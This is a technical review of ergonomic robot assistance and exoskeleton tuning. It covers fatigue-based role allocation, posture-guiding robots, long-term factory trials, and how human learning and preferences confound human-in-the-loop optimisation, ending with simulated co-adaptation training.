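Some postures are harmless for a few seconds and tiring after a few minutes. Merlo, Lamon and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation based on Human Ergonomics Risk Prediction*, therefore kept a running total for the shoulder, elbow, wrist, trunk and neck. They call it kinematic wear. It goes from 0 to 1, and while a joint's RULA score stays at $G$ it grows as

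$$V(t) = 1 - (1 - V_0)\,e^{-Gt/C}$$

Here $V_0$ is the wear at the start, $t$ is the time in seconds and $C$ is the joint's endurance. Merlo and colleagues set $C$ at about 145, so that a joint held at a score of 3 is almost fully worn after 240 seconds. A fresh joint at that score reaches medium risk (wear of 0.25) after 14 seconds and high risk (0.75) after 67 seconds. Even at the best score of 1, it reaches medium risk after 42 seconds.

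Before each action, the software predicts how worn each joint would be if the worker did it. It adds 1 point for every joint at low risk, 10 for medium and 100 for high. An action by the robot always scores 35 points. With five joints, the robot therefore takes over when at least four would be at medium risk or any would be at high risk.

Merlo and colleagues tried this with one worker, who joined three aluminium profiles to a corner piece. To simulate a worker who had been repeating the job, they started the shoulder, trunk and neck at medium wear. The penalty for having the worker do the first action was 32 points, low enough for the software to assign it to her. It gave the second action to the robot because that action would have put a fourth joint at medium risk. The worker did the next two, and the robot did the last, a long reach to another table. When the software ignored accumulated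 wear, it gave all five actions to the worker.

That comparison shows that the allocation rule works as designed, but not that the worker was less tired, because her wear was calculated from a formula and nobody measured her fatigue. The formula assumes that she rests whenever the robot works, and halves her wear about every 34 seconds during that time. If she spent it bent over the bench watching the robot, the software would still count her as recovering. The formula also assumes that an action loads her joints the same way however tired she is, although tired people may well move differently. Merlo and colleagues suggest calibrating the system with workers at different levels of fatigue and testing it on more people.

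Other systems use different signs of fatigue. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, describes one that estimates fatigue from energy expenditure. The system passes tasks to the robot when the estimate exceeds a safe limit and returns them once the worker has recovered. In another, the robot follows the worker's lead at first, then takes on more of the effort as electrodes on the worker's shoulder detect fatigue.

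### Newer systems

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, replaced RULA's whole-number steps with a distance from an ideal posture:

$$f(q) = \lVert w\,(q - q_{opt}) \rVert$$

Here $q$ contains four joint angles, three at the shoulder and one at the elbow, $q_{opt}$ is the ideal posture, and $w$ weights the elbow twice as heavily as each shoulder angle. Every small movement towards the ideal now lowers the score. The robot plans a path for the worker's joints, calculates where the hand would go along that path, and gently guides the hand there through the object they are both handling.

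In 27 trials, three people drilled into a workpiece that the robot held. Their average ergonomic scores were 3%, 7% and 10% lower than when the robot took the most direct path to the same end point. In two more tests, people carried a large object with the robot, and the scores for each arm fell by 0.7% to 5.6%. The smallest reduction, from 2.89 to 2.87, could easily be chance, because the standard deviation was at least 0.10 under both methods. Activity also fell in most of the five arm and shoulder muscles that Li and colleagues recorded. They suggest that the person who gained least from the drilling guidance may have had less flexible joints or a preferred way of moving.

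*Integrating Ergonomics and Manipulability for Upper Limb Postural Optimization* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes a system that also steers a person's arms during two-handed carrying. The system combines a smoothed RULA score with a measure of how well the arms can exert force in each posture, so it does not automatically choose a relaxed posture that leaves the worker too weak for the job.

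*Postural Virtual Fixtures for Ergonomic Physical Interactions with Supernumerary Robotic Bodies* addresses posture that starts out good but becomes poor. Its robot is an arm on a mobile base that carries the load while the user steers it by hand. The software keeps a virtual copy of the robot's hand that follows the real one while the user's posture is good. When the posture becomes poor, the copy stops, and a simulated spring pulls the robot's hand back towards it. The user feels resistance when moving further into the poor posture but can move out of it freely.

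Fourteen people took part in two studies of this robot. The researchers report that participants had better postures than with a controller that ignored ergonomics, and that there was a learning effect. This effect could mean that participants had adopted better habits or that they had learned where the resistance began. Only better habits would help them at another workstation.

| System | Body parts or posture scored | Response | People tested |
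|---|---|---|---|
| Shafti and colleagues | Arm and wrist | Moves the workpiece | 5 |
| Merlo and colleagues | Shoulder, elbow, wrist, trunk, neck | Takes over tasks | 1 |
| Li and colleagues | Shoulder and elbow | Guides the hand through the shared object | 3 drilling, 2 carrying |
| *Postural Virtual Fixtures* | Posture on a smoothed version of RULA | Resists movement into poor postures | 14 |

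These are small experiments on prototypes. None followed assembly workers for weeks to see how posture, pace or fatigue changed once they were used to the robot, and longer studies of posture-correcting robots do not appear to exist. The best long-term evidence from assembly lines comes from studies of exoskeletons.

### One hand position, many postures

A robot that corrects posture by moving a part relies on the worker's posture changing predictably with the position of her hand. But a person can rest a hand on a table and still raise or lower the elbow. The trunk adds more freedom. If a worker's shoulder is 50 cm above her hip, leaning forward 30 degrees brings the shoulder 25 cm closer to the part, so she can reach the same screw standing upright with her arm stretched out or stooping with her arm relaxed.

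Li and colleagues put this in mathematical form. For a hand position $p$, let $Q(p)$ be all the postures that place the hand there. A robot that plans by hand position typically gives each position the score of its best posture:

$$F(p) = \min_{q \in Q(p)} f(q)$$

The worker may choose any posture in $Q(p)$, and by definition none of them scores better than $F(p)$. Since lower scores are better, the robot may underestimate the worker's actual score but can't overestimate it. Suppose the best posture scores 2 at position A and 3 at position B, so the robot picks A. If the worker would stoop at A and score 5, but would stand naturally at B and score 3, then B was the better choice.

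Planning with joint angles, as Li and colleagues do, solves part of this problem because it gives the robot a target posture, but the robot can still act only on the worker's hand. When they measured how closely people's arms followed the planned postures, the errors were smaller than with the direct path but not zero. Their model has no trunk or neck, so stooping would not show up as an error.

Some planners make stronger assumptions. *Human-in-the-loop Robotic Manipulation Planning for Collaborative Assembly* (Raessa, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that hands a worker boards for a cabinet. The robot ranks positions by how evenly the worker's hand could move in every direction, using the body dimensions of an average Japanese worker. It treats the highest-ranked grip as the most comfortable, though a much taller worker might have to stoop to reach it.

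Workers also have reasons to choose a posture that scores badly. They may need to bend their necks to see the screw, or stooping may be quicker than waiting for the robot to move the part. Someone who has done a job one way for twenty years may keep doing it that way.

A simulation by Yazdani, Sabbagh Novin and colleagues (2021), in *DULA*, allows for some of this. Their simulated person operates a robot remotely while software suggests better postures. The person minimises

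$$\sum_t \lVert x_{goal} - x_t \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert q_t - q_t^* \rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the position of the remote robot, $q_t$ is the person's posture and $q_t^*$ is the suggested one. If $\alpha$ is 0, the person ignores every suggestion, and a higher $\alpha$ means more willingness to follow them. With one of the two methods for choosing suggestions, the task took longer without a significant fall in risk, which would give a real worker on a moving line a good reason to ignore the advice. A fixed $\alpha$ can't represent someone who follows suggestions in the morning and gives up on them when the line speeds up. The researchers call the model a likely simplification and say it should not replace studies with people.

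### A shoulder that improves and a neck that gets worse

In a hypothetical case, a worker drives a screw into the far side of a housing. She reaches over the top with her elbow out to the side, so her shoulder scores 4, while her trunk and neck each score 1. The robot raises the housing so that she can reach underneath with her elbow closer to her body, and her shoulder score falls to 2. But the raised housing blocks her view, so she bends and tilts her neck to see the screw, and her neck score rises to 3.

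| | Shoulder | Trunk | Neck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| After | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

A reward based on the shoulder alone improves by 2, although the total hasn't changed, so a robot with this reward would learn to keep raising the housing. Unassisted joints show the same kind of compensation in walking.

Scoring the whole body would remove that incentive, but it wouldn't settle which posture is better. (Adding the scores is a simplification, since RULA combines them with look-up tables.) An engineer who cares most about the worst joint would prefer the new position, because the highest score has fallen from 4 to 3. But time matters too. Suppose the worker holds her arm in position for 5 seconds per screw but has to watch the screw for 20. If each point above 1 is multiplied by the number of seconds it lasts, the old position totals 3 × 5, or 15 point-seconds.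 The new one totals 1 × 5 for the shoulder plus 2 × 20 for the neck, or 45, so by this measure the robot has tripled the strain even though its reward went up.

Shafti's robot would have missed the change in the neck because it scored only the arm. Merlo's robot would have included that change, as long as it calibrated the action with the housing in the new position.

### Eighteen months on Ford's assembly lines

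Factory trials of exoskeletons have lasted much longer than those of posture-correcting robots. The longest was at Ford, among people who work with their arms raised while vehicles pass overhead. According to *Usability, User Acceptance, and Health Outcomes of Arm-support Exoskeleton Use*, 65 workers at nine plants received an arm-support exoskeleton, and 133 others served as controls.

*Effects of an arm-support exoskeleton on perceived work intensity, discomfort, usability, acceptance*, by Nussbaum, Kim and Smets, analyzes groups of 41 and 83 workers at seven plants, after each group had lost more than a third of its members. The workers filled in questionnaires at the start and after 1, 6, 12 and 18 months. About 40% of the data were missing, so the researchers used statistical estimates, which are unbiased only if the missing answers don't differ systematically from the rest. If people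 whose shoulders hurt were more likely to leave, the exoskeleton could look better or worse than it was.

Overall, neither perceived work intensity nor discomfort differed significantly between the groups. Neck and shoulder discomfort showed some signs of improvement, and a few plants had clearer benefits, usually after at least six months. An earlier three-month pilot at two plants had found fewer symptoms and an average of 7.7 hours of use a day.

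Medical records gave a more favourable result. The exoskeleton group made 6 first-time visits to the plant nurse for sprains or strains of the arms or back, against 41 in the control group, which was about twice as large. After adjustment for age, height and body mass, exoskeleton users were 52% less likely to make such a visit. However, the groups were not randomised, and people who volunteer to wear an exoskeleton may differ from those who don't. The large drop in visits is also hard to explain, because reported discomfort barely changed.

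The trial is some evidence against severe compensation, because discomfort in the wrists and lower back did not rise overall, but it can't rule out smaller shifts. Nussbaum and colleagues say that the exoskeleton may have changed how people worked, and that future research should measure those changes. They also had trouble tracking how much people wore it. A worker who used it only on bad days and one who wore it all shift would both count as exoskeleton users.

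About 84% of workers felt positive about the device, but only 62% intended to keep using it. The best predictors of that intention were better job performance and overall comfort. Workers would probably also resist a posture-correcting robot that slowed them down, even if its scores were good.

### Has anyone observed compensation at work?

Kazemi and Srinivasan tested a soft and a rigid back-support exoskeleton in simulated car assembly. Both made people twist the trunk less and bend it sideways more. The soft one also reduced back muscle activity in most of the tasks, but people felt they were working harder with either device. A reward that counted only twisting or back muscle activity would have left out the extra sideways bending and the greater perceived effort.

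*Sensor-integrated industrial exoskeletons for ergonomic risk reduction*, a 2026 review, cites further studies in which trunk movement, pressure under the feet, muscle activity or loading changed in parts of the body that the device didn't assist. It warns that lower muscle activity or a less loaded spine doesn't mean lower demands on the whole body.

A test on a real production line found no such shift. Gillette, Saadat and Butler (2022), in *Electromyography-based fatigue assessment of an upper body exoskeleton during automotive assembly*, recorded 16 workers at Toyota's Canadian plants with and without an arm-support exoskeleton. With the exoskeleton, activity in the front shoulder muscle fell by 3.2% of its maximum, and the biceps, upper trapezius and lower back muscles showed no significant change. This is reassuring about those three muscles, but a slight increase would be hard to detect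 with only 16 people, and the test didn't cover the forearms or legs.

Many studies don't look for compensation. *Biomechanical Effects of Using a Passive Exoskeleton for the Upper Limb* notes that researchers tend to measure only the body areas that a device supports. Asking wearers may not reveal compensation either. In *Short-Term Adaptations to Lifting and Gait Kinematics*, a back-support exoskeleton significantly affected people's balance on one leg, but their ratings of exertion did not differ significantly between conditions.

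These exoskeleton studies show that bodies can shift load or change posture when a device helps one part, but not that an optimiser has exploited the shift, because none of the devices was adjusting itself to raise a score. For robots that move the workpiece, even the shift is only a plausible inference from anatomy and from the joints the robots' scores omit. A fairly cheap experiment could check it by letting people move freely while sensors record the neck and trunk as well as the arm.

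How such shifts develop over time is even less clear, because most exoskeleton evidence comes from short sessions. *Effects of Upper-Limb Exoskeletons Designed for Use in the Working Environment* reviewed 35 studies, 27 of them done entirely in laboratories. Four of the field studies collected data for less than one working day, and only three, including the Ford trial, lasted four weeks or more. *Mapping the evidence on occupational exoskeleton use for the workforce*, a later review, found that most evaluations lasted two hours or less. It also cites a study in which discomfort rose after two to four hours of continuous wear, so many trials would have ended before that problem appeared.

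Even in a recent laboratory study, *A passive upper limb exoskeleton effectively reduces shoulder muscle activity*, participants had no time to get used to the device. An experienced assembler might use it quite differently after a month of practice.

A randomised trial planned for logistics and care workers should fix two weaknesses of the Ford study. Under its published protocol, *Practical applicability and effectiveness of passive, back-support exoskeletons in logistics and care*, the exoskeleton group will receive one of two back-support models for three months, with instructions to use it for at least 75% of their lifting. Participants will keep a daily log, and a motion sensor in the exoskeleton will independently record how much they wear it.

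## Can assistance be tuned on a person who is still learning to use it?

Few laboratories can give a person a month of practice before choosing her device's settings. They usually choose the settings by human-in-the-loop optimisation over a few hours or days, while she is still learning. In *Human-in-the-loop optimization of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Zhang, Fiers and colleagues (2017) tuned four numbers that shape the torque pattern of an ankle exoskeleton, to reduce the metabolic energy the wearer used. The wearer walked for two minutes with each pattern. Many later experiments copied this procedure.

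Slade and colleagues credit optimisation with a fourfold increase in the benefit walkers got from the same laboratory exoskeletons. They attribute the gain partly to finding assistance patterns that suit nearly everyone, partly to fitting the pattern to the individual, and partly to the wearer adapting as the settings change. The search algorithm receives only a score for each setting, which combines all three effects.

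### What a two-minute score contains

Breath readings lag behind the muscles, so two minutes is too short to wait for a steady value. Zhang and colleagues estimated the value that the readings were heading towards. If the reading is $y_0$ when the setting changes and the new steady level is $s$, then after $t$ seconds the reading should be

$$y(t) = s + (y_0 - s)\,e^{-t/42}$$

where 42 seconds is the time constant of the breath-reading model that Selinger and Donelan published in 2014. Suppose the old setting cost 4.0 W/kg and the new one will cost 3.0. The reading is 3.24 after one minute and 3.06 after two. With exact readings, either number would be enough to solve for $s$ and get 3.0. Real breaths are noisy, so the computer fits the curve to all of the readings from the two minutes.

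This corrects for the delay before a change in the muscles' energy use shows up in the breath, but not for the time a person needs to learn. The formula assumes that the muscles' energy demand changes once, when the setting changes, and then stays constant. If the walker would have found an easier way to use the setting half an hour later, the estimate doesn't include that improvement.

### CMA-ES: rank the settings, then move the search

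Zhang and colleagues used an algorithm called the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). *Comparing optimized exoskeleton assistance of the hip, knee, and ankle* describes a later experiment with the same algorithm and the same two-minute estimate. The search repeats four steps.

1. The algorithm draws a group of settings, called a generation, at random from a bell-shaped distribution around its current best guess.
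2. The person walks with each setting, and the algorithm ranks them by estimated cost.
3. The centre of the distribution moves towards the settings that ranked highest.
4. The distribution changes shape. It stretches in directions where good settings lay, grows if successive moves point the same way, and shrinks if they cancel out.

A search over peak torque alone might start centred on 0.50 newton-metres per kilogram. Suppose the first generation contains torques of 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65, which give metabolic rates of 3.3, 3.2, 3.0 and 2.9 W/kg, respectively. If the algorithm keeps the best two torques and gives the best twice the weight of the second best, the new centre is (2 × 0.65 + 0.55)/3, or about 0.62.

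CMA-ES moves its search based only on how the settings within a generation rank. If a night's rest and some practice lower every score in the next day's generation by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the search is unaffected. Christou and colleagues chose CMA-ES partly because it doesn't require a setting's score to stay constant and can test the same setting again later.

Learning can still change how settings rank within a generation. In the invented learning curve from the earlier discussion of ankle exoskeletons, a walker's energy use starts at 3.0 W/kg and settles at 2.3. Over a generation of seven two-minute trials, practice alone would make energy use look about 0.12 W/kg lower with the last setting than with the first. A setting that is really better than another by 0.1 W/kg would therefore rank below it if the better one were tried first and the other last. Because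 the algorithm draws the settings at random, no type of setting is regularly tried late, so this kind of learning mostly adds noise. This holds only if practice helps equally with every setting.

The starting point of the search for good assistance also matters. *Comparing optimized exoskeleton assistance* began its first participant's search from previously optimised patterns, hand tuning and a pilot study, and began the other three participants' searches from the first one's results. This saves hours of walking, but a newcomer's first trials then use patterns from the end of someone else's long search, which may be hard to use at first.

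### Bayesian optimisation and stale readings

Ding, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-loop optimization of hip assistance with a soft exosuit during walking*, name long experiments and noisy measurements as practical obstacles to this sort of tuning. They used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from every past reading. The model predicts a score for every possible setting, including untested ones, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A second formula picks the next setting to test. A common choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which a setting is likely to beat the best one so far, counting any shortfall as zero. This formula can pick an untested setting because it might turn out very good.

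Keeping every reading means the search needs fewer of them, but it causes problems if the person is changing. Christou and colleagues point out that the usual version of the search assumes exact readings and a constant function, so a given setting always has the same expected score. Researchers routinely add random error to the model to allow for inexact readings. Assuming a constant function is a bigger problem, because a reading from the fifth minute counts as much in the hundredth minute as one just taken.

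One remedy is to let old readings lose influence. The model contains a function $k(\theta, \theta')$ that says how closely the scores of two settings should resemble each other. A time-varying version multiplies it by a factor that shrinks with the time between the two readings:

$$k_{time} = k(\theta, \theta')\,e^{-|t - t'|/\ell}$$

Here $\ell$ sets how quickly the model discounts old measurements. Suppose the model initially expects any setting to save 15% of the wearer's energy, and a noise-free measurement of one setting shows a saving of 10%. The ordinary model will predict 10% for that setting for the rest of the experiment. With $\ell$ at 40 minutes, the prediction rises back to 13.2% after 40 minutes and the uncertainty returns to 93% of what it was before any test, which makes the algorithm more likely to test the setting again.

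A cruder remedy is to discard readings older than some limit. With two-minute trials and a 30-minute limit, that leaves 15 readings to tune perhaps four settings. With either remedy, faster forgetting wastes more data that was hard to collect, but slower forgetting keeps more scores that no longer describe the wearer.

Both also treat the change as a result of time passing. But people get better at using a setting by walking with it or a similar one, and a search that drops a setting early cuts that practice short.

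### How short trials can reject the better setting

Suppose that the energy saved with a setting depends on how many minutes $t$ the person has practised with it:

$$\text{saving} = \text{end} - (\text{end} - \text{start})\,e^{-t/40}$$

In an invented example, setting A is easy to use and saves 20% at first, but practice raises this only to 22%. Setting B is awkward and saves 10% at first, but eventually saves 31%.

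| Minutes of practice with the setting | Saving with A | Saving with B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.1% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 20.4% | 14.6% |
| 30 | 21.1% | 21.1% |
| 60 | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| 120 | 21.9% | 30.0% |

The two curves cross at about 30 minutes, and after about 70 minutes of use B has saved more energy in total. An optimiser that tries each setting for two minutes will choose A. Better instruments won't change that choice, because A really is nine points ahead at two minutes.

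Discarding old readings doesn't help B either. If the algorithm returns to B after an hour in which the person has practised only with A, the person will have had four minutes of practice with B by the end of its second trial, and B will score 12.0%. B would need about 26 minutes of practice, or thirteen trials, to match A's first-trial score.

A short warm-up has the same limitation. In *Reducing the muscle activity of walking using a portable hip exoskeleton*, participants had five minutes to get used to the device, including two minutes each at the highest and lowest peak torque. The search could then test each setting with 25 seconds of steady walking because it scored muscle activity rather than breath. Five minutes is enough to stop people from resisting the motors, but on the curves above, B would still be well behind.

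That experiment also compared CMA-ES with Bayesian optimisation, and the same problem affects comparisons between methods. In the first session, participants did CMA-ES first and Bayesian optimisation three days later, so practice could have made Bayesian optimisation look better than it was. In the second session, two groups did the searches in opposite orders, which is the right precaution.

An optimiser could instead estimate where each learning curve is heading, much as Zhang and colleagues estimated the steady breath reading. If the 40-minute time constant were known, readings at 2 and 10 minutes would be enough to calculate that B ends at 31%. But a two-point error in the second reading, which is ordinary in metabolic measurement, would shift that estimate by eleven points, more than the difference between A and B.

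The example is deliberately harsh in assuming that practice with A does not help with B. Real torque patterns often resemble one another, and someone who has learned to relax her calf under one push can probably do so under a slightly later one. CMA-ES also helps by testing clusters of similar settings, so practice builds up around the centre of the search. Tuning and practice together produced large energy savings in the Stanford experiment by Poggensee and Collins, so short trials must be of some use. The risk is greatest for a setting that requires a different way of walking, because nothing else in the search would prepare the person for it.

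Slade and colleagues allow for evaluations lasting from seconds to weeks. Few people could test many settings at length, since 70 settings at 30 minutes each would take 35 hours. A more practical design would have people practice longer with a few quite different settings before the settings are compared. Choosing those settings by their two-minute scores would bring back the original error.

### How long the learning lasts

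Allowing for learning would be easier if everyone learned at a similar rate. *The characteristics of human-robot coadaptation during human-in-the-loop optimization of exoskeleton control* (2018) reanalysed earlier data from eleven people, collected during a search over four parameters of their ankle exoskeletons. To separate each person's learning from the effect of improving settings, the researchers tracked how metabolic cost changed across similar settings that the person had used at different points in the search.

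The cost fell roughly exponentially. The time constant, which is the time taken to reach 63% of the eventual improvement, averaged 238 two-minute trials, or about eight hours of walking. The standard deviation was 207 trials, so the range within one standard deviation of the average runs from about one hour to nearly 15 hours.

The eight-hour average is far longer than the Stanford learning curve suggests. A few very slow learners could have raised it, and an exponential fit is unreliable when the data stop long before the curve levels off. The study also compared settings that were similar but not identical, so some of the fall in metabolic cost may have come from slightly better torque patterns. The wide spread in learning times is probably more useful than the average, because it means that no single warm-up period will suit everyone and that a model with one fixed forgetting rate will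 forget too quickly for some wearers and too slowly for others.

Lakmazaheri and colleagues used a search of 96 two-minute trials with older adults. If the average were right, a person would have done a third of their learning by the end of a search that long, and the selected setting would be the best one for someone who was still changing.

### Six people and seventy settings

The experiment by Christou and colleagues, described earlier as the nearest thing to a real case of a user corrupting a reward, is also the clearest example of practice mattering more than tuning. Their exoskeleton provided assist-as-needed control for gait training. It acted like springs that pulled the hip and knee towards a reference path, but only when the leg strayed outside a band around that path. To personalise the assistance, they used a search that adjusted the springs' stiffness, or how hard they pulled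 for each degree of error.

Christou and colleagues divided each term in the cost function by its expected maximum, then gave the robot's effort a weight of 3, the walker's tracking error a weight of 1 and the total stiffness a weight of 0.1. They describe these weights as giving priority to tracking, which is puzzling because the weight on the robot's effort is three times as large. The real balance, though, depends on how close each term usually came to its maximum.

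The six novices watched their joint movements on a screen and tried to follow the path. The task involved only one leg, to avoid overloading them with information, and the other leg had a constant low stiffness. The score for each one-minute trial excluded the first 15 seconds. They rested for five minutes after each generation of CMA-ES, which consisted of seven settings, and completed five generations a day.

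At the end of each day, the participants walked with three versions of the controller in random order, for three minutes at a time. One used an untuned stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian, one used the best-scoring stiffness the search had found, and one used the centre of the latest generation. They also completed a trial without assistance.

The search looked fairly successful while it was running. It moved towards different settings for different people, and for most of them it made the knee stiffer than both the hip and the baseline. Progress was smooth for four people and more erratic for the other two. But in the validation trials, as described earlier, the group's scores improved from the first day to the second with every version, and tuning made no significant difference.

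Christou and colleagues point to co-adaptation as a possible explanation. The walkers may have had aims of their own, and they may also have been learning, tiring or losing concentration while the algorithm adjusted the springs. These changes may have outweighed any benefit from personalised stiffness. The researchers expect neurological patients to make fewer deliberate adaptations, which would reduce the bias, but also to tire sooner and make more involuntary movements, which would add noise.

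That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out several others. It had only six participants, and their scores varied widely, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from tuning. Each setting was also scored on only 45 seconds of walking. By the second evening, the "best" stiffness was the one with the lowest of 70 noisy readings, which may have been due to luck or to the person trying it late in the experiment, after more practice. Using the centre of the last generation avoids most of that problem, but it did no better, so a lucky reading can't fully explain the result.

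Another possibility is that the optimum is flat, so that many stiffnesses work about equally well. Christou and colleagues accept that controllers based on fixed rules tend to work over a range of settings. The formula for their robot's force makes this likely for a skilled walker. If her leg stays inside the band, the tracking error counts as zero and the springs apply no force, whatever their stiffness. The first two terms of the cost function then vanish, leaving only a small term that is lower for softer springs, so the settings matter less as people learn the path.

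If that explanation is right, the flat optimum is partly a result of co-adaptation, because learning itself flattens the cost. Two additions to the experiment would have helped test this. Repeating the baseline stiffness in every generation would have measured learning directly, as Lakmazaheri and colleagues did with a fixed torque pattern. Testing a wide range of knee stiffnesses on each person after training would have shown whether stiffness still made a difference.

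### Teaching the wearer before judging the setting

If a setting can score badly because the wearer doesn't yet know how to use it, one response is to teach her. Kim, Jeong and colleagues tested this in *Visual guidance can help with the use of a robotic exoskeleton*, with young adults who wore an exoskeleton on one ankle. After a day to get used to it, each person walked with three settings, and the researchers picked out the ones that took the most and the least energy to walk with. Everyone then practised with both. One group saw an arrow on a screen that pointed up or down according to the gap between the intended and the actual ankle torque, while the control group practised without it.

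With the robot's settings unchanged, metabolic cost fell by an average of 0.18 W/kg in the group that saw the arrow and rose by 0.12 W/kg in the control group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The arrow was the only planned difference between the groups, so this is reasonable evidence that brief coaching can change a setting's score.

A second result is harder to interpret. Across both groups, energy use fell by 0.20 W/kg in the setting that initially required more energy and rose by 0.15 W/kg in the one that initially required less. Kim and colleagues suggest that people learned to use the higher-energy setting and that switching between the two, only six minutes apart, disrupted their use of the lower-energy one.

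Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. If people used energy at the same rate in all three settings and each reading had a random error of about 0.1 W/kg, the setting with the highest reading would be the one with the largest upward error. On a second test, its reading would fall by about 0.08 W/kg on average, and the lowest would rise by as much. That would account for roughly half of the observed changes, and more variation in how people walked from trial to trial could account for all of them. This doesn't affect the comparison between the groups, because the researchers chose the settings the same way in both.

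It isn't clear how the arrow helped. It showed people their torque error, but that error didn't change significantly, and neither did the work done at push-off. Shin muscle activity changed differently for the setting that took more energy to walk with and the one that took less, but it didn't differ significantly between the groups. The arrow may have encouraged people to try different ways of walking, as the metronome did in Selinger's knee experiment, or simply to pay attention.

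Coaching matters for tuning only if it speeds up learning. If it cut the time constant in the example of settings A and B from 40 minutes to 10, the curves would cross after seven and a half minutes. That is still longer than a two-minute trial, but short enough for an experimenter to wait. Kim and colleagues didn't measure learning rates. As a next step, they propose tuning the robot first and then guiding the person, which would reject B before anyone had taught her to use it.

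### Asking the wearer which setting she prefers

Some researchers now ask the wearer instead of looking for the right physical measurement. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tuned six numbers that shape the torque of a 3.8 kg hip exoskeleton. The wearer walks with two settings and says which one she prefers, and the algorithm proposes another pair. After 20 comparisons, it selects a final setting.

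The algorithm never sees a score. It supposes that each setting $\theta$ has a hidden value $f(\theta)$ to the wearer, and that she usually, but not always, picks the higher one. In the standard form of such a model,

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(A) - f(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns the gap into a probability and $\sigma$ measures how inconsistent she is. If the two values are equal, the probability is 50%. If the gap equals $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, it is 84%. The algorithm works backwards from her answers to the values that would best explain them. When a wearer had no preference, Liu and colleagues recorded one vote for each setting.

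Five healthy people took part, all already familiar with the device. Sessions averaged about 21 minutes, so each setting got less than half a minute. Participants then preferred the algorithm's final torque pattern to randomly generated ones 90.7% of the time. They were less consistent when the random pattern resembled the tuned one.

A good generic pattern would have been a harder test than a random one. With the tuned assistance, people used 14.5% to 15.4% less energy than when they wore the exoskeleton switched off, but only 8.6% to 13.0% less than when they walked without it. Only two or three of the five people took part in those energy tests.

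The preferred patterns also took less effort. In two participants, random patterns led to about a fifth more peak muscle activity than the preferred ones. Asking people therefore seems to be a quick way to find a decent setting for someone who already knows the device, but the difficulty is in tuning it for someone who is still learning.

### Code revised after one man's feedback

Ma and colleagues used language models that could rewrite an elbow exoskeleton's control code between trials, so the wearer's comments could change more than a few numerical settings. The participant, a 20-year-old man, curled a 2 kg dumbbell, lifted a 2 kg box onto a table and carried a bag of water weighing about 17.5 kg.

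In one case, he preferred a version of the assistance that reduced his triceps activity less. The first code that a GPT model called 6-astra wrote for the dumbbell lift reduced biceps activity by 33.0% and triceps activity by 39.2%, relative to no exoskeleton. He found the lift abrupt and too strong, and had trouble lowering his arm. The model weakened the assistance and changed its timing. He was satisfied with the new version, although it reduced triceps activity by only 20.6%. The model's written goal was to minimise the activity of each target muscle, so on that measure alone the revision was worse. It was probably still the right change, because people don't keep wearing a device that resists them when they lower their arm.

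The paper's claim that all four model families provided effective assistance after one revision is overstated. With the revised code from the DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models, the man could complete every task, but he reported being "highly dissatisfied" with the assistance in two of the three.

He also always tried the revised code after the original. In box lifting, he rated all five revised versions more favourably overall, even though activity in some muscles rose with most of them. The revisions may well have been better, but by then he also had more practice with the exoskeleton. One dumbbell program stayed the same after feedback, but he was already satisfied with it the first time, so it couldn't serve as a check on familiarity.

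Code revised around one way of moving can also be poorly suited to another. When he raised his arm to the side before curling the dumbbell, the revised 6-astra code gave too little help, and his mean triceps activity rose from 4.9% to 16.5% of its maximum. A wearer who changes her technique as she learns could run into the same problem outside a planned test.

### Do preferences change with exposure too?

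They probably do, but neither 2026 experiment shows this directly. Liu and colleagues checked their participants' choices just after the search, which shows that the choices were consistent within a session, but not whether the same people would choose the same torque a month later. The best hint is still that the Stanford walkers changed their minds about the assistance, though nobody measured this systematically.

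A change in the wearer's taste would cause the same problem for this method that learning causes for an energy score. The method treats the hidden value $f(\theta)$ as fixed, so an answer from the first minute counts as much as one from the twentieth. The search by Liu and colleagues is fast because it draws 90% of its candidate settings from a distribution centred on those the wearer has liked so far, but this could make the problem worse. A novice who dislikes strong pushes would soon stop receiving them, and would never get the practice that might have changed her mind. In the earlier example, she would very likely prefer A to B after trying each for half a minute.

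A change in preference isn't always an improvement. A walker may come to prefer a stronger push because she has learned to use it, or because she has got used to doing less. In therapy, the second is called slacking, and a controller that followed the patient's preference would keep increasing the help. Having her choose between the same pairs of settings in the first hour and the tenth would show whether her preferences had changed. To find out why, the experimenter would also need to measure her energy use with each setting and what she could do with the motors off.

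## Can a controller be trained against a simulated person who adapts?

A person in a laboratory can try perhaps a hundred exoskeleton settings before the experiment becomes too long. Several groups therefore train the controller in a physics simulation, alongside a muscle-driven model of the wearer that is also learning. The model can walk for months of simulated time without any wait for breath readings. If it adapts as people do, the controller will have been trained with an adapting user before a real person wears the device.

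Yuan, Androwis and Zhou (2026) describe a method for training a hip exoskeleton controller against a simulated person who adapts in *SMAT* (Staged Multi-Agent Training). A follow-up paper, *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation*, tested whether the resulting controller reduces real people's energy use.

### A simulated walker and a simulated robot

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy turns observations into actions, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely.

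SMAT has two policies, one for the simulated person and one for the exoskeleton. The person's policy has 65 inputs, which cover joint angles and velocities, muscle activations, the forces under the feet and the target speed. It outputs an activation between 0 and 1 for each of 26 leg muscles. The exoskeleton's policy receives only the recent angles and velocities of the two hips and its own recent torques. A real device can measure all of these, so the trained policy can run on hardware without muscle sensors. Both policies act 50 times per simulated second.

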